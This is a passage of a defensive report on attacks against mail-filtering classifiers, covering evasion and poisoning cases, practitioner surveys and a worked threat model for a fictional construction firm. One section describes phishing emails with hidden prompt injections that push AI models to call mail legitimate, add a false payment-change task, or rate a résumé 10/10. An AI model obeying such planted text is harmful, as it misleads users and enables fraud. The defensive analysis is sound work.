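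Between January and October 2024, the experts confirmed 5,181 malicious emails. At least 270 of them, or 5%, contained many line breaks followed by a long random text, which resembles the padding that Wittel and Wu tested on SpamBayes. Boulila and colleagues think this may have diluted the signs of phishing, but they can't tell which technique got a particular email through. To judge whether padding helped, they would also need to know what share of the blocked mail was padded. If that share was also 5%, padding made no difference, but if it was only 1%, padded emails were much more likely to get through.

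Another 35 emails contained a QR code with extra characters in front of the web address. A phone ignored the extra characters and offered to open the site. The researchers tested three leading commercial mail security products in April 2024, and two failed to find the link and classed the emails as harmless. The mistake occurred before classification, in the software that extracts links, so a better classifier would not have helped. Both products can now read such codes.

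Phishers often kept the harmful page away from the classifier. Of 1,267 emails that led to fake login pages, 74% used Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that lets people through and blocks automated visitors. A security scanner that can't pass Turnstile's test never reaches the login page. Phishers also prepared their domains in advance, and the median domain was 24 days old when the email arrived. Many filters treat new domains as suspicious, so waiting is a cheap way to improve one of the infrastructure features in Allagan and colleagues' price list.

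One phishing trick resembles the small changes made to images in experiments. Links in 103 emails led to pages that shifted every color by four degrees on the color wheel. A person would hardly notice the shift, but it might mislead a tool that compares the page with the genuine one. The phishers needed only one fixed instruction in the page's code, with no access to a model.

Almost half of the malicious emails contained no link or other web content. Many were plain messages meant to start a conversation, such as a false claim that a bill was overdue. A filter has only the sender and the text to use in classifying these messages.

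### Simple tactics and AI tools

This later evidence supports the claim that attackers commonly use simple tactics, and it shows that such tactics still appear in mail that gets past commercial products. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who have modern AI tools, because Ji and colleagues' pages date from 2023 or earlier and the five companies' emails date from 2024. Neither study measured whether AI had helped to produce the pages or emails.

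Microsoft's 2026 campaign also used a simple trick, invisible characters, although AI security research had made them well known the year before. Attackers may therefore adopt research ideas that are easy to apply.

AI tools also weaken one of the economic arguments for the claim. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without obvious common features, not optimisation. Language models can now do much of that work. An attacker could have a model write thousands of versions of an email and try them on a private copy of a filter. This systematic search would need no gradients, and the resulting emails would look like ordinary business mail.

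A company should therefore plan first for simple tactics, and for a wider variety of them than appears in older data. The lack of recorded gradient attacks does not prove that nobody is searching for weaknesses in its filter.

### Hidden instructions for assistants

An email can carry hidden instructions for the filter that decides whether to deliver it, or for an AI assistant that reads it after delivery. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign whose instructions were for assistants. The security company Barracuda described the campaign on October 7.

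The sample looked like internal mail, with the same address as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on reputation. The visible text was a request to open a password-protected attachment, which is hard for security tools to inspect. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary.

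Barracuda also described an invoice that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. In another example, a résumé contained an instruction for an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. The résumé is the closest of these to an attack on a classifier, because the score may decide who gets an interview.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino gives no figures for how often assistants followed the instructions. The campaign that Microsoft measured targeted filters but contained no instructions. The one Barracuda described did contain them, but it used other methods to get past filters. Neither campaign shows that criminals are using hidden instructions to change a filter's verdict, although such instructions have changed some language models' verdicts in laboratory tests.

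SpamBayes can't follow instructions, so this attack would not change its scores in the way the sender intends. But a company may use SpamBayes to filter its mail and a language model to summarise what arrives. The language model then needs its own entry in the threat model, with controls such as having a person approve any payment or change of supplier details, as Barracuda advises. Removing invisible text before either program reads the message would help against both campaigns.

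### Attempts to corrupt training data

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", so that it would learn to accept such messages. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described the attacks in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Google recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figure for how much extra spam got through.

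If the Gmail spammers controlled the accounts that sent the reports, they didn't need to trick users into marking spam as legitimate, which Huang and colleagues thought would be hard. An outsider would have to take over an employee's account to do the same to a company's private filter, so the company should limit how much one account can change the training data.

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, is a much more famous case but weaker evidence of poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. MITRE's ATLAS lists the case as poisoning, but some of the posts only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no change to the model. The public record does not establish how much of the abuse came from what Tay had learned.

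ATLAS also describes a case involving VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one file into many variants and had uploaded them within a short time. Some variants didn't run, but detectors still classed them as that ransomware. A company that trained on those labels would have learned from broken files. The case confirms that an outsider can put altered samples into a shared source of training data. It doesn't show that any company's detector became worse, or why the person did it.

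### Junk for training crawlers

Some website owners feed junk to the crawlers that collect training text for AI models. Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can fill those pages with babble. Cloudflare launched a similar service, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. Cloudflare says the service is meant to waste crawlers' resources and identify them, and that it uses real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to pass poisoned data to crawlers to damage AI models.

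These cases show that people are trying to contaminate training data, some of them to cause harm, but not that any finished model has become worse. Developers can remove obvious babble before training, but plausible text with small errors is harder to find. The backdoor experiments don't settle whether untargeted junk makes a model worse, because their poisoned documents all taught the model the same response, and untargeted junk doesn't.

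A company that builds its filter on somebody else's language model can't inspect the training data for either problem. But it can keep a fixed set of its own labeled mail and test every new version of the model on that set. These tests would reveal a general decline in performance, though probably not a backdoor whose trigger the company doesn't know.

### Demonstrations on live products

Researchers have also attacked commercial products to find out whether laboratory methods work on them. In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed how to copy the security company Proofpoint's mail filter. They collected the scores that the filter wrote into email headers, trained a substitute model to predict them, and used it to find words that would give an email a better score. The weakness is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue of software flaws. In 2020 Microsoft wrote that the first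 such entry for a machine-learning component in a commercial system had appeared that year, but did not name the product.

The demonstration shows that a real mail filter can leak scores and that an attacker can learn from them, but it provides no evidence that spammers did so. Any filter that writes a score into a header may leak it if a reply or bounce message returns the header to the sender. A company can check for this in a few minutes by sending test messages from an outside account and reading everything that comes back.

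Also in 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber attacked the antivirus product Cylance with a method similar to adding good words to spam. They found that its model rated a particular video game as safe, so they copied text from the game's program file and added it to the end of malicious files. The added text did not affect how the malware ran. The method got close to 90% of a sample of 384 malicious files past the model. Cylance confirmed that the technique could get past one component of its product in some circumstances, and changed the product. Again, the researchers demonstrated an attack but did not find a criminal who had used it.

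Such results go out of date quickly. Google has added a neural network that examines images of web pages since Lei and colleagues attacked Chrome's phishing filter, so *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) tested evasion on the new version. A company that cites a demonstration in its threat model should record the product version and whether the supplier has fixed the weakness. The method may remain useful to attackers after the fix, since the Cylance attack resembles much older attacks on spam filters.

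### What goes unrecorded

The attacks that work best are the least likely to appear in any of this evidence. The five companies' 500 malicious emails a month include only those an employee recognised and reported. The true number is 2,500 if staff report one malicious email in five, and 25,000 if they report one in 50. A company can estimate its reporting rate by sending staff simulated phishing emails, but the estimate will be too high if real phishing is more convincing than the simulation.

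Reports also make trends hard to interpret. Confirmed phishing emails at the five companies averaged 885 a month from March to December 2023, and malicious emails averaged 518 a month in the first ten months of 2024. The number may have fallen because filters improved or because fewer people recognised the phishing they received.

The same problem affects which kinds of attack researchers see. In the 2024 data, 73% of the emails that led to a working fake login page led to an imitation of one of the companies' own login pages. Boulila and colleagues point out that attackers who study a company may be better at getting past its filters, and that employees may be more likely to notice a bad copy of a page they use every day.

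Apruzzese and colleagues' sample came from pages that the detector was unsure about. In the system that Draganovic and colleagues describe, a phishing page that lowers the detector's confidence far enough counts as harmless and never enters the queue of uncertain pages. The sample would therefore miss skilled attackers' best pages, and researchers who rely on it could underestimate how skilled attackers are.

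Microsoft found its campaign because the sender used characters that almost never occur in legitimate mail. That method would not find a spammer who adds ordinary business words. To look for this kind of evasion, a company could have people check a random sample of delivered mail, including messages that the filter scored as clearly legitimate. But if one email in 100,000 is malicious, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. Checking delivered messages that scored just below a threshold would find more, but it would miss the most successful evasions.

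Small-scale poisoning is even harder to detect. Google could see the attempts on Gmail because they involved huge numbers of false reports. The focused attack that Nelson and colleagues tested used at most a few hundred emails. If such an attack sent a rival's bid to the spam folder, the company might never know it had arrived, and the bidder might assume another offer had won.

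## What surveys show about how organisations prepare

Incident records leave out attacks that nobody noticed or made public, so researchers and governments have also surveyed the people who build and protect machine-learning systems. The answers are useful evidence of what organisations do, what access they allow and what their staff believe, but they also leave out attacks that staff didn't notice.

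### The interviews of 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and some also wrote its 2019 guidance. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care, finance and government. The sample included no start-ups.

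Of the 28 organisations surveyed, only three were securing their machine-learning systems. Twenty-two were not and lacked the right tools, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. The paper's introduction gives the number lacking tools as 25, which seems to include the three government bodies. Five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

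Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted such attacks. One analyst worried mainly about malware and spear phishing (fraudulent email aimed at a particular person) and found attacks on machine learning "futuristic" by comparison. But if a company relies on a classifier to catch spear phishing, an attack on that classifier is part of the spear-phishing threat.

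### Worries and risks

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples, a form of evasion. The full published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

Organisations were not asked how likely each attack was, so this ranking reflects only expected harm. Each organisation could name only one attack, so an attack that every organisation considered the second most harmful would have scored zero. Most recorded attacks on mail systems are evasion, though this may be partly because evasion is easier to notice than poisoning.

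Publicity can also affect survey answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first partly because of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, although that case is weak evidence of poisoning. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its choice.

A larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), also found that those who knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about each kind of attack than those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many attacks they had experienced. The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which altered training data would delete the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

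There is little more recent evidence on practitioners' concerns about attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Five of the eight who had worked with neural networks named poisoning as the most likely kind of attack. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With only 12 people and several statistical tests, some of these results could be due to chance.

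A company can use its staff's worries to decide what training they need, but its threat model shouldn't use them to estimate how likely attacks are. In a related criticism, Yuan and colleagues argue that interview studies measure practitioners' awareness of attacks rather than the attacks' effect on users.

### Attacks that practitioners report

In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 practitioners (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. That figure greatly overstates the evidence for attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues asked for a description of each case and sorted the answers:

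| Description | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or blank | 9 |

Even the five relevant cases are uncertain. Two of the evasion cases were recognition errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved people who used spam to improve their job searches. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, a threat that an organisation worried only about outsiders would miss.

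In answer to a different question, one survey respondent described a case that the table leaves out, in which users tested comments on the organisation's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned so that others could get past them. These users were doing by hand the black-box search that Lowd and Meek studied.

The sample makes it hard to estimate the rate of attacks from these numbers. Nine people the researchers contacted declined because they knew too little, had no exposure to the subject or considered it irrelevant to their work, so the survey may overstate how common attacks are. But up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, which could lower the figure, and undetected attacks would also lower it.

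Practitioners may not know how many attacks they miss. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers spread evenly around the middle of a 100-point scale, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

The 2022 survey found that organisations that had experienced a circumvention had more protective measures. They may have added the measures afterwards, or organisations with better monitoring may notice more attacks. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

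### What access outsiders have

The 2023 survey is more useful for a threat model because practitioners are well placed to know what access they allow. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 of them what outsiders could see and do, and compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs, but not obtain the model or its training data. A quarter (25.1%) allowed no access, and another quarter left at least one of the questions unanswered.

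White-box evasion applies to few of these systems. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both the model and a way to send inputs, while 34.6% gave them a way to send inputs, whether or not they also shared the model.

Another 7.4% let outsiders send inputs but not see the results. A company mail filter normally belongs in this group if it doesn't leak scores or labels in replies. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on attacks that work without feedback, such as those developed on a substitute model.

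They also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the minimum that published black-box evasion attacks need:

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

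The lowest option on the published questionnaire is "fewer than 10", so some of the systems in the first row may allow a few queries.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query counts that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The rows from 100 upwards add up to 28.9% of systems, or about two thirds of those that allow any queries. An attack that needs only a handful of queries could work on up to 44.4% of systems.

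The survey covered the total number of queries over a system's lifetime, but researchers often report the number needed for each altered input. Montaruli and colleagues needed about 30 queries per phishing page. At that rate, an attacker with a limit of 100 queries could alter only three pages. The survey has no data on how many systems reveal confidence scores, because its researchers dropped that question after trial interviews.

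Access to training data was rarer. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access, and 6.6% said that the data were public. In an earlier review of poisoning research, most papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Among the surveyed practitioners, 30.3% took no training data from public sources and 20.4% took less than 10%.

This criticism doesn't apply to the most relevant mail experiments. Nelson and colleagues disabled SpamBayes with attack emails equal to 1% of its training messages, and Koh and colleagues used 3% or less on the Enron mail. Attackers can also poison training data without using public sources. If a company retrains its filter on incoming mail, anyone can add to the training data by sending an email. The company could still truthfully answer that outsiders can't access the data, because they can't read or edit the stored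 messages. For its threat model, the company should ask who can contribute training data as well as who can open the files.

The figures also cover only the access that organisations knowingly permit. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that an attacker who has broken into a network will often find it easier to tamper with an AI system directly than to compute an input that fools it. They also describe attacks through suppliers. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and loading such a file could run the attacker's code. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents started from somebody else's model and trained it further on their own data.

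Respondents who knew more about AI security did not report significantly tighter access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may determine access instead. For example, a public webmail service has to accept new accounts even if its security staff would prefer to restrict them.

The 2023 survey has a stated margin of error of about 6%, but this assumes a random sample, and the researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities. The answers also cover many kinds of AI system, so none of the percentages is an estimate for mail filters.

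### How practitioners picture an attack

Interviews can reveal why a company overlooks an attack route that its own staff could describe. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies. Each participant drew the workflow of a machine-learning project and marked where an attacker might strike. The researchers then described specific attacks and asked how each would apply to the project.

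Participants often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary break-ins. One said that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although poisoned data could have arrived in a normal user upload. Someone who thinks of poisoning this way might protect a mail filter's server but never consider the messages the filter learns from.

Seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models, and four said that security was somebody else's responsibility. One participant, whose service let the public upload images, did not consider poisoning a concern because the company had seen few attempts at abuse. But a small poisoning attack may leave no obvious signs, so the low number of observed attempts is weak reassurance.

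Thirteen participants mentioned defences, and all named ordinary security measures such as passwords or encryption. Eight also mentioned measures that make attacks on machine learning harder, such as human checks or retraining, but their companies often used these only to improve quality. A company that doesn't know a check also protects it from attack may remove the check to save money. The threat model should therefore record which everyday procedures the company relies on for security.

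Many participants described the whole workflow, sometimes with several models in sequence, while most papers attack a single model in isolation. This wider view would help a company find problems outside the classifier, such as the failure of two commercial mail products to read QR codes.

### Preparation since 2024

The best recent figures come from two surveys commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). For the *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, interviewers telephoned 350 businesses in nine sectors that were using AI or considering it, in January and February 2024. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI (IFF Research, 2025).

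DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of that group, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices to manage its risks. According to the law firm website Alston Privacy, a third of the group had no plans to introduce such practices.

About half of these businesses had prepared in the earlier survey and a quarter in the later one, but the samples are too different to show whether preparation has changed. The later survey aimed to represent all UK businesses, most of which are very small, while the earlier one selected particular sectors. The earlier group may have paid more attention to security, since 78% had taken some step in the past year to identify security risks, compared with 52% in the later one. The surveys do show that many businesses lack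 AI-specific practices.

Neither figure directly measures preparation for evasion or poisoning. A business might count a rule about what staff may type into a chatbot as a security practice for AI. Another might use a mail filter that relies on machine learning and not think of itself as using AI.

The general security figures may therefore be more useful for mail. Phishing affected 38% of businesses in the past year, though DSIT warns that the survey covers only attacks that businesses identified and were willing to report. Only 22% had tested their staff, for example with mock phishing emails, so most can't use such a test to estimate how many malicious messages go unreported. 15% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, although a company that buys its filter depends on the supplier to keep the training data clean. A quarter of all businesses, and 76% of large ones, had a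 formal plan for responding to incidents.

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which MITRE's ATLAS now provides. They also asked for plans that security staff could follow when someone attacks a model. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society still ranked developing such plans third among the most cost-effective improvements, behind a shared library of security resources and standards for simulated attacks. Companies will probably have to write their own instructions for recovering from, for example, a poisoned mail filter.

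## A worked threat model for a company mail filter

Calder Construction, a fictional building company with 150 staff, receives about 10,000 emails a week, half of them spam. It runs its own copy of SpamBayes at the default thresholds. Subcontractors bid for work by email, and some of the contracts are worth more than $1 million.

Spam goes to a spam folder. Messages the filter can't classify confidently, about 100 a day, go to a queue. Two office staff check the queue and have time for 150 messages a day. Anyone can press a "report spam" button on a message in their inbox. Every Sunday night a program retrains the filter on the past four weeks of mail, about 20,000 legitimate messages and 20,000 spam.

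### What Calder has to protect

Calder's main assets are the money it might pay to a fraudster, the bids and orders it might miss, and its reviewers' time, all of which lie outside the filter. Microsoft advises teams to write down what a system must never do. Calder's rules are that the filter must never delete a message and that no retrained filter may go live until a person approves it.

The technical assets are easier to forget. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) lists the data that a machine-learning system depends on and describes how each kind can fail. Labeled training data fail when someone changes enough labels, but validation data, which some systems use to decide when to stop training, can fail after a single change. SpamBayes doesn't train that way, but Calder uses test messages to decide whether a new filter goes live, so a few wrong labels in that set could let a bad filter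 through. Calder therefore lists its test set as an asset, along with the training mail, the labels, the thresholds, the saved copies of old filters and the change log.

The change log is on the list because of a threat in Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a threat model for a small program that recognises pictures of huskies. In that threat, someone alters the model file and then denies it, and without a log nobody can prove otherwise. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool suggested 96 threats for the program, and the author picked nine to test. The author also kept an entry for users who upload mislabeled pictures, although the program doesn't learn from uploads. This is good practice because a later redesign could make the entry relevant, as it already is at Calder.

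### Where outsiders' data enters

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can put in |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The mail server accepts a message | Text, links, attachments and a forged sender name |
| Website form | The website emails a visitor's text to staff | Any text, under Calder's own address |
| Blocklist | A list of known spam sources labels their mail as spam | Training text whose label the sender can predict |
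| Scoring | SpamBayes splits the message into tokens, scores it and routes it | Words that the reader never sees |
| Review queue | Two people label the unsure messages | The content and number of messages they have to read |
| Report button | An employee's click changes a label to spam | Clicks, if the outsider has stolen a staff password |
| Sunday retraining | A program counts the words in all the labeled mail | Anything that entered at an earlier stage |
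| Release | The new filter replaces the old one | Nothing, unless someone has broken into the server |

Spammers have long hidden text that the filter scores but the recipient doesn't see. Bursztein, who reported the attempts to poison Gmail's filter, also describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy when an email repeated the same multipart attachment. The spammer used this to add an invisible first part full of reputable web domains.

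The blocklist protects against spam, but it also adds mail to the training set, automatically labelled as spam. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* that known spam sources can exploit this. Their mail will be labelled as spam whatever it contains, so they can fill it with words chosen to distort the filter.

### The five entries

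Calder's managers rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. An impact of 3 means a loss of up to $25,000, 4 means up to $250,000, and 5 means more. A likelihood of 5 means every week, and 1 means Calder found no case in the incident records it checked.

| | Malicious mail let through | Legitimate mail blocked | Mail pushed into the unsure band | Junk in the training data | Poison aimed at one sender or topic |
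|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and motive | A fraudster after a payment or password, or a spammer after sales | Someone who wants a supplier's messages to go astray | A spammer who wants a person to see the message, or a rival who wants to delay other mail | A vandal, or a spammer who wants staff to give up on the filter | A bidder who wants a rival's offer to vanish, or an employee with a grudge |
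| Access needed | An email account | A way to get text into other people's mail, such as a thread they quote | One email account, or many for a flood | Mail that reaches the training set | Mail that reaches the training set and a guess at the target's wording, or one staff account |
| Evidence | Strong: attacks on real companies and many experiments | Weak: arithmetic and plausible routes | Moderate: experiments, and real pages in one detector's unsure queue, but no proof of intent | Moderate: clear experiments and real attempts on Gmail, but no measured damage | Limited: a clear laboratory result from 20 target emails |
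| Impact | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Prevention | Sender checks, removal of hidden text, a phone call before any change of bank details | Separate scores for quoted text and website forms | Known correspondents first in the queue, similar messages in groups | Source limits, a length limit, release checks | A watch list of names, verified test mail, a second route for bids |
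| Signal | Staff reports, and a monthly check of delivered mail that scored just below a threshold | A daily look at spam-folder mail from known correspondents | More than 150 unsure messages in a day, or a cluster from similar senders | A jump in legitimate mail that the new filter blocks or marks unsure | A watched name in mail labeled spam, or an invited bidder who goes silent |
| Response | Remove the message from all inboxes, reset passwords, call the bank | Deliver the message, tell the sender, start a clean thread | Hold the queue and add reviewers | Stop retraining, restore the last good filter, remove the junk | Stop retraining, restore the last good filter, search the spam folder, extend the deadline |
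| Owner | Finance manager | Mail administrator | Office manager | Head of IT | Purchasing manager |

### The hard judgements

The finance manager owns the first entry because the best protection against the loss is to phone the supplier before Calder changes any bank details. Some malicious mail will get past any filter, and a company that makes the mail administrator responsible for fraud may neglect the payment procedure. Bursztein recommends combining a classifier with other mechanisms, such as sender reputation, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Calder counts the phone call as one of these mechanisms.

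Blocked legitimate mail and targeted poison can cause the same harm, but they need different repairs. If an attacker's words are in a quoted thread, the filter still works correctly, and starting a clean thread solves the problem. If the attacker has changed the word scores, every later message from that sender is at risk until someone rebuilds the filter. Calder lists the two threats separately so that whoever finds a missing message checks which one happened. Scoring the message with last month's filter usually shows which.

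Attacks that push mail into the unsure band fit naturally into STRIDE-AI, because Mauri and Damiani count a model's output as failed when it conveys little useful information. The impact score of 3 assumes that Calder holds unsure mail until somebody reads it, though that reader may still deliver a convincing fraud. If the office manager set the queue to release automatically at 5 p.m., the attack would give senders a way into every inbox, and its impact would rise to 4.

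Junk in the training data gets an impact of 4 because, with a useless filter, 150 people would each lose perhaps an hour a day. At $50 an hour, two days of that costs $15,000, not counting losses from late orders. The owners of the email classifier that Shapira and colleagues assessed considered attacks on availability less critical, because disruption alerts them and they can respond quickly. An outage at Calder should be short for the same reason, but only if somebody can restore an older version of the filter that day.

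Targeted poison is the hardest threat to rate. Its likelihood is rated 1 because no cases have been recorded, but a successful attack would leave few traces. Suppose hiding a bid costs Calder $300,000, and invoice fraud costs it $60,000 once every three years. If targeted poison succeeded once every 15 years, each threat would cost an average of $20,000 a year. No published evidence shows whether the true rate is higher or lower. The effort the controls require is a better guide to whether to use them, and the easiest takes the purchasing manager an afternoon.

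### Provenance

Calder records when each training message arrived, which domain sent it, who or what labeled it and which filters trained on it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partners in four countries, recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter. It also recommends that anyone who revises the data sign the revision.

Signatures matter most for labels. Suppose a subcontractor called Heron Steel appears in 12 of the 20,000 legitimate messages and in no spam. If an employee, or a thief with the employee's password, reports all 12 as spam, SpamBayes raises the score of the name "Heron" from 0.04 to 0.96. An outsider who sends 60 spam messages containing the name raises it only to 0.83. Without a record of who reported the messages, Calder couldn't tell an attack from honest mistakes.

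Cryptographic checks reveal changes to a message after Calder has stored it, but they don't catch mail that was already poisoned when it arrived. The ledger is mainly useful for recovery. Once Calder identifies one poisoned message, it can look up everything else from the same senders, with the same label and in the same week. Marshall and colleagues' test is whether you could trace a problem in your data to the point where it entered.

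### Limits on one source

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply a large part of the training data. A company can cap the number of examples from each source or give each further example less weight. Calder trains on at most ten spam messages per sending domain. If all 60 poisoned emails come from one domain, only ten count, and "Heron" gets 0.46, a score SpamBayes ignores. If the attacker spreads them over six domains, all 60 count and its score returns to 0.83. A word-list attack with 400 emails, 1% of the training set, would need 40 domains.

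So the cap makes a targeted attack slightly harder, and makes ruining the whole filter harder by a larger amount. The tests in *WAPP* give reason not to expect more. Limiting each internet address to 30 records added nothing to that firewall's other defences. Another check let the firewall learn only from pages that at least 50 addresses had used, and the researchers' adaptive attacker passed it by using 60. A separate rule, on how common a character has to be, stopped that attack.

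The cap should not apply to mail from established correspondents. A customer may account for 400 legitimate messages in the training set. If Calder counted only ten of them, an attacker could turn that customer's product names into signs of spam with a fortieth of the effort. But Calder caps mail labeled legitimate from senders nobody at the company has ever written to, because any spam that fooled the filter would be among those messages.

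Reports need their own limit. Bursztein assumes that attackers will use any feedback button against legitimate users, and advises against letting feedback trigger a penalty directly. At Calder, a report against a known correspondent goes to the review queue before it can change a label, so the 12 clicks would not change any labels unless the reviewer agreed with them.

The simplest fix for the blocklist is to block the mail without training on it. For companies that want to learn from such mail, Miller and colleagues propose describing spam with two word-count models instead of one, if the data justify the second. On a public collection of spam, the second model captured almost all of the attack mail and left the first essentially unchanged.

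### A test set out of reach

Calder keeps 1,000 test messages, 500 of each kind, on a machine that the retraining program can read but not write to. Two people must agree on each label. Calder never adds incoming mail to the test set automatically, because an attacker could then write part of the test. Test messages also stay out of the training set, because a filter tends to do better on messages it was trained on.

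A test set of this size can catch a word-list attack that makes the filter misclassify a third of legitimate mail. It would probably miss an attack on Heron Steel. Heron sends 12 of every 20,000 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, so a random sample of 500 contains 0.3 of its messages on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.0006)^500 ≈ 0.74

In about three out of four tests, the poisoned filter could block all of Heron's mail and score exactly as well as a clean one. If the sample included one Heron message, accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points. For a filter with a true accuracy of 98%, chance alone can move the result of a 1,000-message test by about 0.9 points in either direction.

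Even if the filter blocks none of the 500 legitimate messages, the true rate of blocked legitimate mail could be as high as 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Calder receives 5,000 legitimate messages a week, so at that rate it would lose 30 of them.

A random sample would need about 5,000 legitimate messages to have a 95% chance of including one from Heron. Choosing messages deliberately requires far fewer. Mauri and Damiani recommend special test cases of high interest, because a model can keep its overall accuracy while its results on particular inputs become unacceptable. Calder adds three verified messages from each of its 150 most important correspondents and reports each correspondent's results separately, because an average over all 450 messages would hide a failure on the three from Heron.

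This still leaves out a subcontractor who has never written before. But the purchasing manager knows which companies Calder has invited to bid and can write a mock bid in each one's name for the test. Mauri and Damiani also warn that careless choices can trigger needless retraining, so if a mock bid fails, someone checks whether it resembles a real one before blaming the filter.

### Checks before a retrained filter goes live

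On Monday morning the new filter scores the past four weeks of mail without delivering anything, and Calder compares its labels with the old filter's. Bursztein suggests this kind of comparison, on either past mail or live traffic. The comparison covers all 20,000 legitimate messages, including the 12 from Heron. Suppose the new filter blocks 40 messages that the old one delivered. This may be ordinary variation if they come from 35 senders, but if 12 come from Heron, somebody investigates. The comparison slightly understates the damage, because the new filter has trained on those same messages.

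Calder also compares each new filter with one from three months earlier. If it compared each filter only with the previous week's, and allowed the new one to block an extra 0.2% of legitimate mail, an attacker could reach 2.6% in 13 weeks without raising an alarm. The company would then be losing 130 legitimate messages a week.

The WAPP researchers found that such checks depend on realistic test data. Their system scores each new rule by the evidence behind it. In a test on 108 artificial but legitimate values, the higher-scoring rules caused no false alarms. But those values contained few kinds of characters, and the researchers concluded that the score mainly reflects how much data supports a rule, not whether the rule is safe. Calder would make a similar mistake if it tested only on tidy English messages when some suppliers write in Polish or send mostly part numbers.

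The person who runs the retraining doesn't approve the release. A draft outline of controls for AI that makes predictions (NIST, 2026) includes change control, impact analysis and separate test environments. One of its two examples is a program that screens job applicants' résumés and learns from later interviews and hires. Like the mail filter, it takes in documents from strangers. The outline is incomplete, but a company can already use it as a checklist.

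### Quarantine

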